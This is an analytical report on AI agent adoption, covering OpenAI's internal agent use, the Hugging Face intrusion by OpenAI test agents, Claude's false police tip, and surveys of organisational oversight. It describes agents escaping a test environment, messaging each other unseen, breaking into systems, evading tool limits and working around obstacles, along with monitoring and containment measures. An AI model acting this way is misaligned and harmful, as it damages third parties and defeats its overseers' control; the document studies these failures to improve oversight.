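Communication, analysis and research infrastructure are broad categories, and some of the narrower tasks probably fall inside them.

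OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved, so the rise from 23% to 46% was not measured on a fixed set of tasks. If researchers moved on to harder tasks, the agents improved more than the figures show. For the September report, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If those tasks failed more often than the rest, the reported success rates were too high.

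### Sixteen agents and one researcher

OpenAI reported in September that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents produced. Staff who worked on the company's latest models told it that people had supplied most of the main ideas, although one person who trains the base models credited an agent with important suggestions.

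Suppose a researcher gives 16 agents each a task that would take a person four to eight hours. At a success rate of 35%, five or six agents will finish alone, and about ten will fail or need help. The researcher doesn't know in advance which ten, and according to TechRadar, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting, so the researcher has to check all 16 results. Two hours of checking a day would allow seven and a half minutes for each.

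A researcher can reduce the load by giving agents work that is easy to check. When an agent watching a training run reports a crash, the researcher can tell within minutes whether it is right, but flaws in a new piece of infrastructure may go unnoticed for weeks. Agents have a high success rate at monitoring and a low one at infrastructure, so they are least reliable at some of the work that takes longest to review.

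Agents have also replaced some contact between colleagues. Several OpenAI teams have held office hours where researchers could bring experiments that had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped its sessions. OpenAI treats this as a gain, and it probably is one, since the researchers got their answers sooner. But when twenty agents each fix the same odd fault privately, a team may miss a larger problem that it could have noticed if twenty people had come to it for help.

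### Does the tenfold gap mean underuse?

In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth, nearly ten times as much. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* describes a similar spread in running time across the whole company, where by June the top 1% of daily users were regularly running more than 60 hours of agent work a day.

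OpenAI describes its heaviest users as pulling further ahead. In dollars they are, but the ratio has gone up and down.

| 2026 | Median per day | 90th percentile per day | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | over $600 | over $7,000 | about 12 |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 | about 7 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 | about 10 |

This gap may suggest that most of the staff are underusing agents, and some probably are. The median quadrupled in about two months, probably faster than the research itself changed, so August's figure was low partly because some people had not yet learned what agents could do for them. The increase may also reflect newer models that were more expensive to run or more useful.

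But the gap has other explanations that need no correction. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects and have less to hand over to agents. Agents succeed four times in five at watching training runs but only one time in four at writing code for running finished models, so people who write that code are right to use them less. The heaviest users may also be wasting money, as Amazon's staff did when a leaderboard rewarded them for it. To tell underuse from good judgement, OpenAI would have to compare people who do the same work and measure how much they finish for the money spent.

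At list prices, a company would spend about $550,000 a year, counting 230 working days, on the median researcher's agent use. OpenAI runs its own models and does not pay list prices, so an outside firm that uses far fewer agents is not necessarily behind.

OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. The answers show strong enthusiasm, but the choice was hypothetical, and the developers in METR's first trial had felt faster while working more slowly.

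OpenAI sells agents, so it has a reason to present them as useful, and it measured its own staff. It also published unflattering numbers, such as the 25% success rate, and cautioned that more code and more experiments don't prove that research is moving faster. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but so did the computing power available for them. The reports are good evidence that agent use has risen sharply, but much weaker evidence of what OpenAI gained from it.

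*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a warning about the dangers at the same time as the September figures, and called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory.

### From late May to 20 July

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems, agents running on those models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes a timeline, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds an alert in June.

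| Date | What people saw and did |
|---|---|
| Late May | One OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, neither of which they were allowed to do |
| June | An alert goes off, but the test continues |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents' activity has brought down an internal service; staff repair it and the tests resume |
| 11–13 July | The intrusion peaks |
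| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity, and staff begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |

Counting from 11 July, OpenAI took eight days to detect the intrusion and nine to understand whom its agents had attacked. Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion three days before OpenAI's own alarm went off.

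The delay looks much longer if counted from late May, when the agents were already doing things they should not have been able to do. A team at OpenAI noticed this almost at once, but the people who could stop the tests did not know for about seven weeks.

### Why the warning did not get through

On 5 July the leaders handling the incident did not know that agents had been passing messages to one another, or what that meant. They knew about a crashed service and some exposed passwords, and they fixed both, which was reasonable for the problem they thought they had. But rebuilding the service also wiped the messages, so they lost a chance to find out what the agents had been doing. The tests then restarted, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet.

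OpenAI has not explained why the team that saw the signs did not tell the people in charge of security, and says it is still reviewing how its staff handled them. The rules it has since introduced suggest part of the answer. They set out when staff must pass on a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve restarting it. If a researcher in May had no clear instruction on any of these points, a strange but apparently harmless finding could easily have stayed within the team, as the radar log did at Opana in 1941.

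A gap in monitoring made this worse. OpenAI already had software that looks for signs of trouble in a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes down as it works. This software was checking many of the company's training runs and most of its staff's everyday use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI had also switched off protections that its customers' versions have, because it wanted to measure what the models could do at full strength. That is a good reason to remove a filter that blocks attacks, but it doesn't explain why no monitor was reading the results as they came in, since a monitor that only reads would not have changed them.

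The most likely explanation is that staff trusted the test environment to contain the agents, so they assumed they could wait until the tests were over to review what had happened. That was sensible for a sealed environment, and OpenAI had tested the seal. After late May, one team had evidence that the seal leaked, but the procedures still relied on the old assumption. OpenAI was therefore both underusing its monitoring and misusing its agents.

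The tasks also added to the danger. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. When OpenAI later studied the agents' messages, it found that 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. An agent with an impossible task, ample computing power and no accepted way of giving up will keep trying, and the longer it tries, the further it may stray. OpenAI now trains its models to stop or ask for help when a task seems broken. A time limit on each task would achieve much of this without new training.

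Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some should have led it to respond earlier, but adds that this is clear in hindsight. This is partly fair, since a company that runs thousands of agents will see odd behaviour every day, and most of it will turn out not to matter. The June alert is harder to excuse, because someone had designed it to flag behaviour that deserved attention.

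### What OpenAI changed, and what it cost

On 20 July OpenAI shut down the service in which its models ran during training, and later restored it with tighter restrictions. The company also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on the newest models it planned to release for two weeks. At the end of August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and all tests in which its stronger models use tools. When the monitor finds something dangerous, it pages researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Before July, somebody needed a good enough reason to stop a test, but after a severe alert somebody now needs a good enough reason to continue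 it, which is closer to how a trading halt works. OpenAI wants to shut down the worst cases automatically in future.

Thirty minutes is much better than eight days, but it is counted only from when the monitor raises an alarm. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It made that claim after improving its monitors with what it learned from this incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how well they would detect a kind of misbehaviour nobody has seen before.

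Monitoring also uses computing power. For the riskiest work, it can take about 20% as much as the agents it checks, according to a Ukrainian report, irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*. At that rate, a company whose agents need 1,000 processors would have to buy another 200, or take them from other work, to keep its agents' output the same.

When OpenAI further restricted its Astra model, researchers mostly moved to models with fewer restrictions. OpenAI added the new limits to Astra, which it had not yet released, on 7 August because early evidence suggested that the model might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks. Over the next week, the number of processors assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85%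 of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class work had used about a quarter of the processors, and that the total in use fell by only about 2%.

Very little equipment stood idle that week, which is reassuring, at least for that period, to anyone worried about the burden of oversight, but less so to anyone who expected the limits to slow the company down. Research that depended on Astra was delayed, though, and OpenAI says its response as a whole took a lot of engineering effort and lost it time. The July shutdown had a larger effect, and computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their way of working.

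OpenAI also moved staff to safety and alignment research, which aims to make models do what people intend. The working time it recorded for this research rose by 77% between January and September, and grew faster after the incident. Some of the increase came from new hires and some from researchers who transferred within the company, and the transfers left fewer people for other projects.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

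OpenAI's disclosure led its competitor Anthropic to start searching its own records on 23 July. Anthropic found cases in which Claude might have reached the internet, and stopped all its cyberattack tests the same day. A smaller incident had begun five days earlier, in a part of the company's work that the search did not yet cover.

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. It claimed to remember seeing someone who matched a description near the scene. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* explains that Anthropic had the model invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The instructions told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not forbid it to submit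 a form.

Each of those prohibitions makes sense, and together they would cover most of what could go wrong on a shopping site. On a police site, the harm came from an action that nobody had listed. The agent could reach every public form on the internet, so the rule writers would have had to imagine each kind of form in advance. It would have been simpler to let the model fill in forms and have software block the final click. That would have worked on the police site even if nobody had anticipated a form about murders.

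The police website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached an investigator. The police have not explained why the site marked it that way. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* mentions that the model left the name and contact details blank, which may have contributed.

Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it. The police say the company told them about it on 7 October, 81 days after it was sent. ITmedia gives the date as 8 October, after Anthropic had finished its technical checks. The delay of about nine days between finding the tip and reporting it did no harm because the tip was in a spam folder. If detectives had been following it up, they would have lost those extra days to a witness who did not exist.

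### Reading the records too late

Anthropic found a longer delay than the one involving the police tip. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did during a test. The search found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems, but it missed a set of transcripts. In August, staff came across that set while gathering material for METR and found a fourth case, from January.

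| Incident | Happened | Company found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | from 11 July | 19–20 July | 8 to 9 days |
| Claude sends the false tip | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three cases | April | late July | about 3 months |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | August | about 7 months |

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A quick scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed, finding the same four cases and nothing else as serious. At one minute per transcript, a person working 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 77 years to read the 9.2 million, so Anthropic had little choice but to use software, despite the risk of shared blind spots.

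People at OpenAI had seen the signs but the information was not passed on, whereas at Anthropic the evidence was in records that nobody had read. Better rules for passing on concerns would not have helped with the false tip, because nobody had a concern to pass on until September.

Anthropic acknowledges the cause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company watched some of its high-risk tests as they ran, but in most cases it used software to check only a sample of transcripts afterwards. By the spring it was also producing training exercises for its models faster than it could vet them, and a person had to decide on every exercise that the software flagged. In April it froze changes for about a month and found problems in over 10% of the exercises in use. Its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty exercises in training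 too long.

That last finding bears on OpenAI's 30-minute rule, which depends on tired people deciding correctly, under time pressure, that an alarm is false. Anthropic chose a stricter design for attempts to escape a test environment. Software blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and then tells a person. A false alarm there ends one test, but wrongly stopping a training run that has been going for weeks might be a serious setback, which may be why OpenAI left the decision with people for now.

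After it found the false tip, Anthropic ended the automated process that had produced it and added a check for future tests. In October it also cut off internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. Tests that depend on live websites have to wait, as Patriot crews had to wait for permission after they shot down friendly aircraft, though the Patriot rule had no stated condition for ending it.

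### Limited harm, voluntary disclosure

Both companies say that the damage was small and that they came forward themselves. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, sorts the cases into four groups. In these, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on someone else's server, submitted sensitive forms, got round a token or fee that guarded some data, and used link-shortening services to evade a limit on one of its tools. Anthropic judged the impact minimal in every case. It withheld the organisations' names at their request and to protect their systems, and it briefed the White House. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the company attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle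 when it should have stopped.

Philadelphia's police accepted that the effects were limited but credited their own safeguards. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* quotes them calling the two-month delay "unacceptable". Their criticism is fair, because the spam filter kept the harm small and Anthropic would have taken just as long to find a tip that had sent detectives to someone's door.

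OpenAI's case is similar. It disclosed its part in the intrusion a day after connecting it to its agents, and said the incident had not affected its customers' data or its products. That statement did not cover Hugging Face, from which the agents took a limited amount of private data. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more detail, while OpenAI promised a technical report without naming a date. It published a 37-page report on 26 August, together with a 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group.

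According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked the two outside groups to analyse only events from 7 to 13 July. That period includes the intrusion but not the signs in late May, the alert in June, the response of 5 July or the alarm of 19 July, so the public account of how OpenAI noticed, or failed to notice, comes almost entirely from OpenAI. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has since sued the company. OpenAI says the lawsuit has no merit.

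Disclosure may also become less voluntary. In Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), White House officials describe notifying the government of such incidents, and correcting them, as "not optional". But The Next Web reports that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the damage at OpenAI, a research model the company never meant to release.

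One argument for going easy on companies that report themselves is that a company that expects punishment for every discovery has less reason to search. Anthropic found the January case and the false tip because it went looking for them. The police in Philadelphia might answer that they would rather have been told in July. A deadline for telling the people affected, counted from the day of discovery, would partly address both concerns. It would have shortened the nine days Anthropic took after discovery, but not the 72 days before it.

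The measured delays all come from incidents that a company found and chose to publish. Incidents that nobody has found yet are missing, so the typical delay could be longer. Companies also seldom publish problems that staff catch within minutes, and including those would bring the average down.

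## Ordinary companies and public bodies: agents added to old procedures

OpenAI and Anthropic build the agents they use, and both changed their procedures within weeks of finding trouble. Most other organisations buy agents and add them to procedures designed for people. In surveys, their managers say they are adopting agents faster than they are reorganising work around them.

Studies of individual firms and agencies suggest that checking, approval and scattered information hold agents back even where the software does well in trials. But these studies are small, and none tested whether an organisation could safely relax its checks.

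### What the surveys count

The most quoted figures come from the consulting firm McKinsey, which surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion were "scaling" agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%.

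A company counts as "scaling" agents if at least one department has moved past experiments and pilots. No more than about 12% of respondents reported scaling in any single line of work, such as IT or marketing. The Irish Times overstated the result when it wrote that agents were "being used widely in 40 per cent of companies" of this size. McKinsey counted people answering for their employers, and a company with agents in one department may not use them widely.

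In 2025, MIT Sloan Management Review and the consulting firm BCG surveyed more than 2,100 executives, using a looser measure of adoption. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Agentic AI Adoption Is Outpacing Corporate Redesign, MIT SMR–BCG Study Finds* reports that 35% of companies had begun using agents, presumably including those that had only started a trial, and another 44% expected to do so soon. Deloitte used a stricter measure in a survey of 501 American business leaders. According to News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026), 15% had many agents working together at scale, and 42% were still testing small numbers.

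McKinsey, BCG and Deloitte all sell advice on adopting AI, so they gain when managers worry about falling behind. Even so, McKinsey reported that only 37% of its respondents credited AI with any contribution to their organisation's profit, about the same as a year earlier.

The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 small-business owners who had completed the bank's training programme. Owners who sign up for a business course are probably keener on new tools than most, but only 18% of those who used AI were using agents, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026).

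The main official surveys in the United States and Britain cover AI in general, so their figures are only a rough upper limit on the use of agents. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that in early May, 19.8% of American businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics found that 35% of businesses with ten or more staff used AI in June. Only a tenth of those, or 3.5% of all businesses that size, used it extensively.

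| Source | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinkoff and colleagues | People at organisations worldwide | Scaling agents in at least one function | 40% (large), 22% (smaller) |
| MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East | Executives worldwide | Company has begun using agents | 35% |
| News Anyway | US business leaders | Many agents working together at scale | 15% |
| The Tribune | US small-business owners who use AI | Using agents | 18% |
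| U.S. Census Bureau | US businesses of all sizes | Any AI in the past two weeks | 19.8% |
| ONS | UK businesses with ten or more staff | Any AI | 35% |

*AI Adoption Research*, an older survey commissioned by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, did ask about agents. Interviewers telephoned 3,500 businesses in early 2025. Technopolis Group, which helped to run the survey, reports that 16% used AI and that agents were the least used kind. Agents have improved so much since then that the result is mainly of historical interest.

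Official figures also depend on wording. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and then changed this to "any of its business functions". *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) shows how the change broke the series. Among businesses with at least 250 staff, about 12% answered yes in September 2025, and about 30% did by February under the new wording. The average for these businesses had reached 40.7% by early October. That is close to McKinsey's 40%, but the Bureau's figure covers AI of any kind, so McKinsey's respondents probably work for companies that are bigger or further ahead than a typical large employer. An executive order has required the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence" since 19 October, which may disturb the series again.

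Estimates of AI use also depend on how surveyors weight the answers. Suppose nine firms have 10 staff each and no AI, and a tenth firm has 910 staff and uses it. Then 10% of firms use AI, but 91% of employees work at a firm that does. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared two American surveys from late 2025, one of which found that 18% of firms used AI, while the other put the figure at 78% when weighted by employment. Weighting accounts for only part of that gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports figures of 18% of firms and 32% weighted by employment from the same Census survey. About 117,000 businesses answered that survey, only about a tenth of those asked, and firms with no interest in AI may have been less likely to reply.

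Adoption is also shallow. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions, and that 66% used it only to help people with tasks, without replacing any. Deloitte found that only 5% of the leaders it surveyed called their business processes highly prepared for agents, and that companies were mostly adding AI to existing processes.

### Inside twelve companies

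*Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies about the AI tools they used in software development. Seven companies used AI only as an assistant to a person. Four had given agents limited jobs, such as analysing faults or reviewing code, and one let several agents divide up a task. Engineers at four of the 12 companies had tried more advanced agents than they were willing to put into everyday use.

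One of these four companies, which works under safety rules, built agents that analysed possible malfunctions, rated how severe each would be and drafted a table of requirements. It kept the system experimental because the rules require a company to document how a tool can fail, which is hard when the tool may give different answers to the same question.

The interviewees described four barriers:

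- Knowledge was scattered across code, documents and regulations that different teams maintained.
- The models did poorly with company-specific languages and hardware.
- Their output varied and was hard to check.
- Confidentiality rules kept some data on the company's own premises, where it could run only smaller, weaker models.

These barriers made each other worse. An engineer at one company said there was "an unfair comparison between the developer and the agents" because the agents did not have all the information.

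All four companies that had given agents jobs of their own still had people verify the results, and one required two people to review each piece of code. Two interviewees said that for complex work it was quicker to write the code themselves than to check what the AI had written. But one company said that its code-review agents had cut the time to fix a bug from days or weeks to hours. Human review therefore cancelled out the time saved on some tasks but not on others, depending largely on how easily software could check the result. Software can compile and test code, but it can't test whether a list of requirements matches what the customer wants.

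These accounts come from people reached through professional networks that favoured those already aware of AI, and seven of the companies had more than 1,000 employees. Smaller or less interested firms have probably made less progress. The study is good evidence of what stops capable companies from using agents more, but it doesn't show how common each obstacle is elsewhere.

*Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why an agent can do well in a trial and poorly at work. In its example, a human resources employee has to work out staff members' service dates after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the facts may be in a handbook, a merger agreement and an outside consultant's files. Some sources contradict each other, others are confidential, and a deadline affects whom to ask first. The paper calls this *organisational difficulty*, as opposed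 to the technical difficulty of the task itself.

They then examined 522 prominent benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare AI models. Only 118 (23%) were presented as testing any feature of organisational work, such as divided authority or information held by several people. Hardly any involved working with colleagues. A manager who expects an agent to do as well in the office as on a benchmark is therefore assuming that somebody has already found the information and obtained the permissions it needs.

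The finding is about tests, and agents might handle organisations well if anyone measured it. The paper itself notes that around 1,200 agents coordinated through a message board before the Hugging Face break-in. Two of its four authors work at Mercor, which supplies AI developers with training and test material and would benefit from demand for new benchmarks.

Old procedures can also be worth keeping. Kristina McElheran and colleagues, in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), used Census data on American manufacturers from 2017 and 2021. They found that productivity fell after a plant adopted AI, while earlier adopters that survived grew faster later on, much as the productivity J-curve predicts. At older plants, about a third of the loss came from abandoning structured management practices. The study covered industrial AI that predates current agents, but it suggests that managers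 who discard established routines when they adopt a new tool may lose productivity as a result.

### Approvals in German public bodies

For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials, each from a different agency. In these agencies, separate units or officers look after data protection, security and accessibility, and they can veto a project. Project teams consult them at specific events, such as the start of a project, a new kind of data or a new feature. After approving a project, a unit generally does not keep monitoring it.

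This approval process works if a system changes only when its owners change it. But an agent may start doing something new when it meets an unfamiliar kind of case, and no one would think to ask for a new approval. The EU's AI Act rests on a similar assumption about the pace of change.

The approval step can also cause underuse that nobody records. The officials described relations between project teams and compliance units as adversarial, with long rounds of revision. Some admitted to "self-censorship", reducing a project's scope before the compliance unit saw it. A count of rejected projects would not include these cuts. Officials who worked in joint teams, where compliance staff helped run the project, reported more success and less friction.

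Schmitz and colleagues argue that agents would produce far too many events for the compliance units to handle one by one. They want the departments that use agents to take over most of the daily oversight, with a central body coordinating it. The officials were describing ordinary digital projects, so the claim about agents is an inference, though a reasonable one. The proposal would also give more work to staff outside the digital units. The officials said these staff had heavy workloads and few digital skills, and saw oversight of imperfect tools as one more burden.

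Six interviews can't represent a whole public sector, and all six officials had taken a course on AI that one of the researchers coordinated. Some of the separation between units is deliberate, because EU law requires data protection officers to be independent. A company could merge its compliance staff into its project teams more freely than a ministry could.

### Budgets, pay and forecasts

Annual budgets also assume that a department's needs won't change much within a year. Suppose a department sets aside €12,000 for agents, expecting to spend €1,000 a month. If its spending starts at €1,000 but grows by half each month, it will have spent €8,125 after four months and will run out in the fifth. The manager must then either stop useful work until January or find the money elsewhere without the usual scrutiny. About a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said that operating costs had limited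 their organisation's use of AI. McKinsey did not ask whether this was because of yearly budgets or because organisations judged that the work was not worth the price.

Pay and rank may discourage managers from using agents. In many companies a manager's grade depends partly on how many people report to them, so a manager who replaces half a team with agents could lose status even while doing the job better. Several human resources executives and specialists told the Irish Times that this was a current issue at some organisations. Kit Krugman, chief people officer at the software company Altana, said that companies would have to rethink how they pay people. But they all agreed that no existing manager would take a pay cut for replacing half a team with agents. The incentive is plausible, but these interviews don't show that it has slowed the adoption of agents.

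Managers' forecasts are better evidence of their beliefs about pace, because forecasts can be compared with what happened. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year. A year later only 14% reported that it had, yet 39% now expect a reduction in the coming year.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern among nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. Nine in ten said that AI had not affected jobs or productivity at their firm in the past three years, yet on average they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% in the next three. Deloitte's respondents also expect change to speed up, with 31% thinking their company will have rebuilt its processes around agents by 2028 and 74% by 2030.

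These managers expect AI to have large effects soon, but they say their processes are not ready for agents. This could lead to misuse as easily as underuse, for example if a company cut the staff it needed to check its agents.

### How many agents one person can follow

A manager's span of control can grow in two ways, because companies are giving each manager more people and each of those people more agents. Meta reportedly has up to 50 people for each manager in one part of the company. If each of the 50 runs three agents, the manager is also responsible for 150 agents. A manager who spent a full 40-hour week only on the agents would have 16 minutes for each.

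Brian Elliott, a former technology executive who advises companies on the future of work, told The Irish Times that he runs no more than two or three agents at once. More than a tenth of OpenAI's researchers have run 16 or more at once at their peak. The difference may come from the work, the tools or how closely each person checks, and neither figure measures how many agents someone can supervise well. An organisation running 500 agents at once would need 167 people if each watched three, or 32 if each watched 16. Most organisations will have far fewer agents active at any moment than they own, which reduces the number of supervisors they need but makes that number harder to plan for.

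The National's *UAE among global leaders in AI agent adoption, analysis shows* (2026) describes a survey of 685 chief information officers in eight countries, 9% of whom said their organisation had more than 500 agents. Only 10% said their organisation could reliably find and contain a problem agent within one or two hours. In the United Arab Emirates, 80% had seen an agent act within its technical permissions but against the organisation's intentions or policy.

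Dataiku, which commissioned the survey, sells tools for managing AI, so it has a reason to emphasise the danger. The survey's figures are also estimates, which few of the officers had probably tested. Dataiku's advice is still sound. An organisation should keep a single list of its agents and name an owner for each. It should also plan who may stop an agent, as Knight Capital had not done for its trading software, and practise stopping one.

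Executives who decide how many agents each person should run may underestimate the strain. In McKinsey's survey, 47% of middle managers and staff reported at least one ill effect from using AI, such as mental fatigue or feeling overwhelmed by the amount of output, compared with 31% of executives and senior managers.

### Routine approval and fading skill

Careful and careless reviewers can both have a high approval rate. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day and four of them are harmful. A perfect reviewer would approve 98% of them. A reviewer who rejected four requests at random would also approve 98%, but would stop a harmful one only about once every 12 days. An organisation can tell the two apart only by checking which requests each reviewer rejected. Anthropic did this with its paid testers, who missed about seven in eight of the dangerous commands it had planted.

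Mitchell and colleagues argue that such reviewers get worse with time, because people who oversee agents lose practice, as Bainbridge saw with operators of automated machines. Experienced developers who supervise coding agents, for example, tend to assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. Newcomers may never acquire the skill.

They add that companies train models partly on people's approval. If tired reviewers accept anything that reads smoothly, a model can learn to write smooth summaries that discourage a closer look.

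The argument comes from a position paper that draws together other people's research, much of it not about agents. That research includes studies of pilots and other operators of automated machinery, and a small early study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. None of the studies it cites followed the same overseers of AI agents for years. The general risk is well established from automation, but how quickly it affects people who oversee agents is not known.

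Critics might say that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns pages for someone to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise while it is still working. They also doubt that people have time to adapt, because agents are changing so fast. Neither side has measured whether people adapt. Experienced users may learn where agents usually fail, but they may also learn to trust them too much.

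Several of their remedies take little time or effort. Reviewers can write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. People who gain from a quick approval should not be the ones giving it. Staff can also regularly do some of their work without AI. If a team works twice as fast with agents and spends one day in ten without them, its output falls from 2 to 1.9 times the old level, a loss of 5%. That loss may be worth accepting to keep staff able to spot mistakes, although a manager who measures only output will see a decline.

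Another proposal is to track whether reviewers spend less time on each request, or disagree with the agent less often, as the work gets more complicated. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that staff will change their behaviour to suit the measure. Amazon's staff did this when the company ranked them by their use of AI.

### Needless delay or justified caution

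Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Practical Guide to Agentic AI Transition in Organizations* that most organisations leave much of what agents can do unused. In their view, managers first met AI as a chatbot and still see it as something that answers questions, so they never consider giving it a whole process. They also think that engineering is no longer the main constraint, because AI can write most of the code, and that organisations should focus on deciding what to delegate and where people should step in.

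They base this on their experience of building such systems, and two of them work at Deloitte and Accenture, which sell this kind of help. They tested their approach on one small tourism business. They describe a real possibility, but they did not measure how much work agents could safely take over at the organisations they consider too slow.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that human and organisational change will do more to determine how fast it has effects. On this view, slow adoption is normal for a powerful technology and does not prove that managers have failed. They also see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. The interviews at the 12 companies are consistent with this, since most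 agents in everyday use there worked on or near code.

Both sides agree that organisations change more slowly than software, but disagree about how much of the delay is useful. A Tata Consultancy Services survey of over 1,300 leaders, described in Sostav's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека*, found that only 10% of organisations let agents make decisions in several functions without a person's agreement. This doesn't settle the disagreement. People who see unused capability will call the other 90% timid, but many of those organisations may be right to wait if only a tenth of organisations can contain a problem agent within two hours.

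McKinsey's survey offers some support for redesigning work. McKinsey classes 6% of its respondents as high performers, meaning that they credit AI with at least 5% of profit and with significant value. Nearly three quarters of these said that their organisation had fundamentally redesigned workflows, against a quarter of the others. Since there were 92 high performers and 1,429 others, about 16% of respondents whose organisations had redesigned workflows were high performers, compared with about 2% of the rest. Successful companies may also have had more money and better managers to begin with, so the redesign may not have caused the profit.

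Factory owners who kept their steam engines were often right, and a calculation could show when. An approval step can be assessed in a similar way. Suppose a review delays a project that would save €2,000 a week. Without review, one project in 20 would cause €500,000 of damage, and the review prevents half of these cases, so it is worth €12,500 per project on average. A five-week review costs €10,000 in delay and is justified, but an eight-week review costs €16,000 and is not. The organisation should shorten the eight-week review, not abolish it, because having no review would cost more than a five-week review does.

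Few organisations seem to know these numbers, but they could record what each review changed and how long the project waited while nobody was looking at it. If reviewers almost never change anything, either the projects are safe or the reviewers are not reading them. Planting errors in some projects would show which is true.

New companies provide another test. If firms without old procedures used agents much more than established competitors in the same trade, and made serious mistakes no more often, the established firms would have little excuse for their delay. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger and more productive firms use AI more, which is partial evidence. But they did not compare mistakes, and young firms may do work that suits AI better or take risks that an established company can't take.

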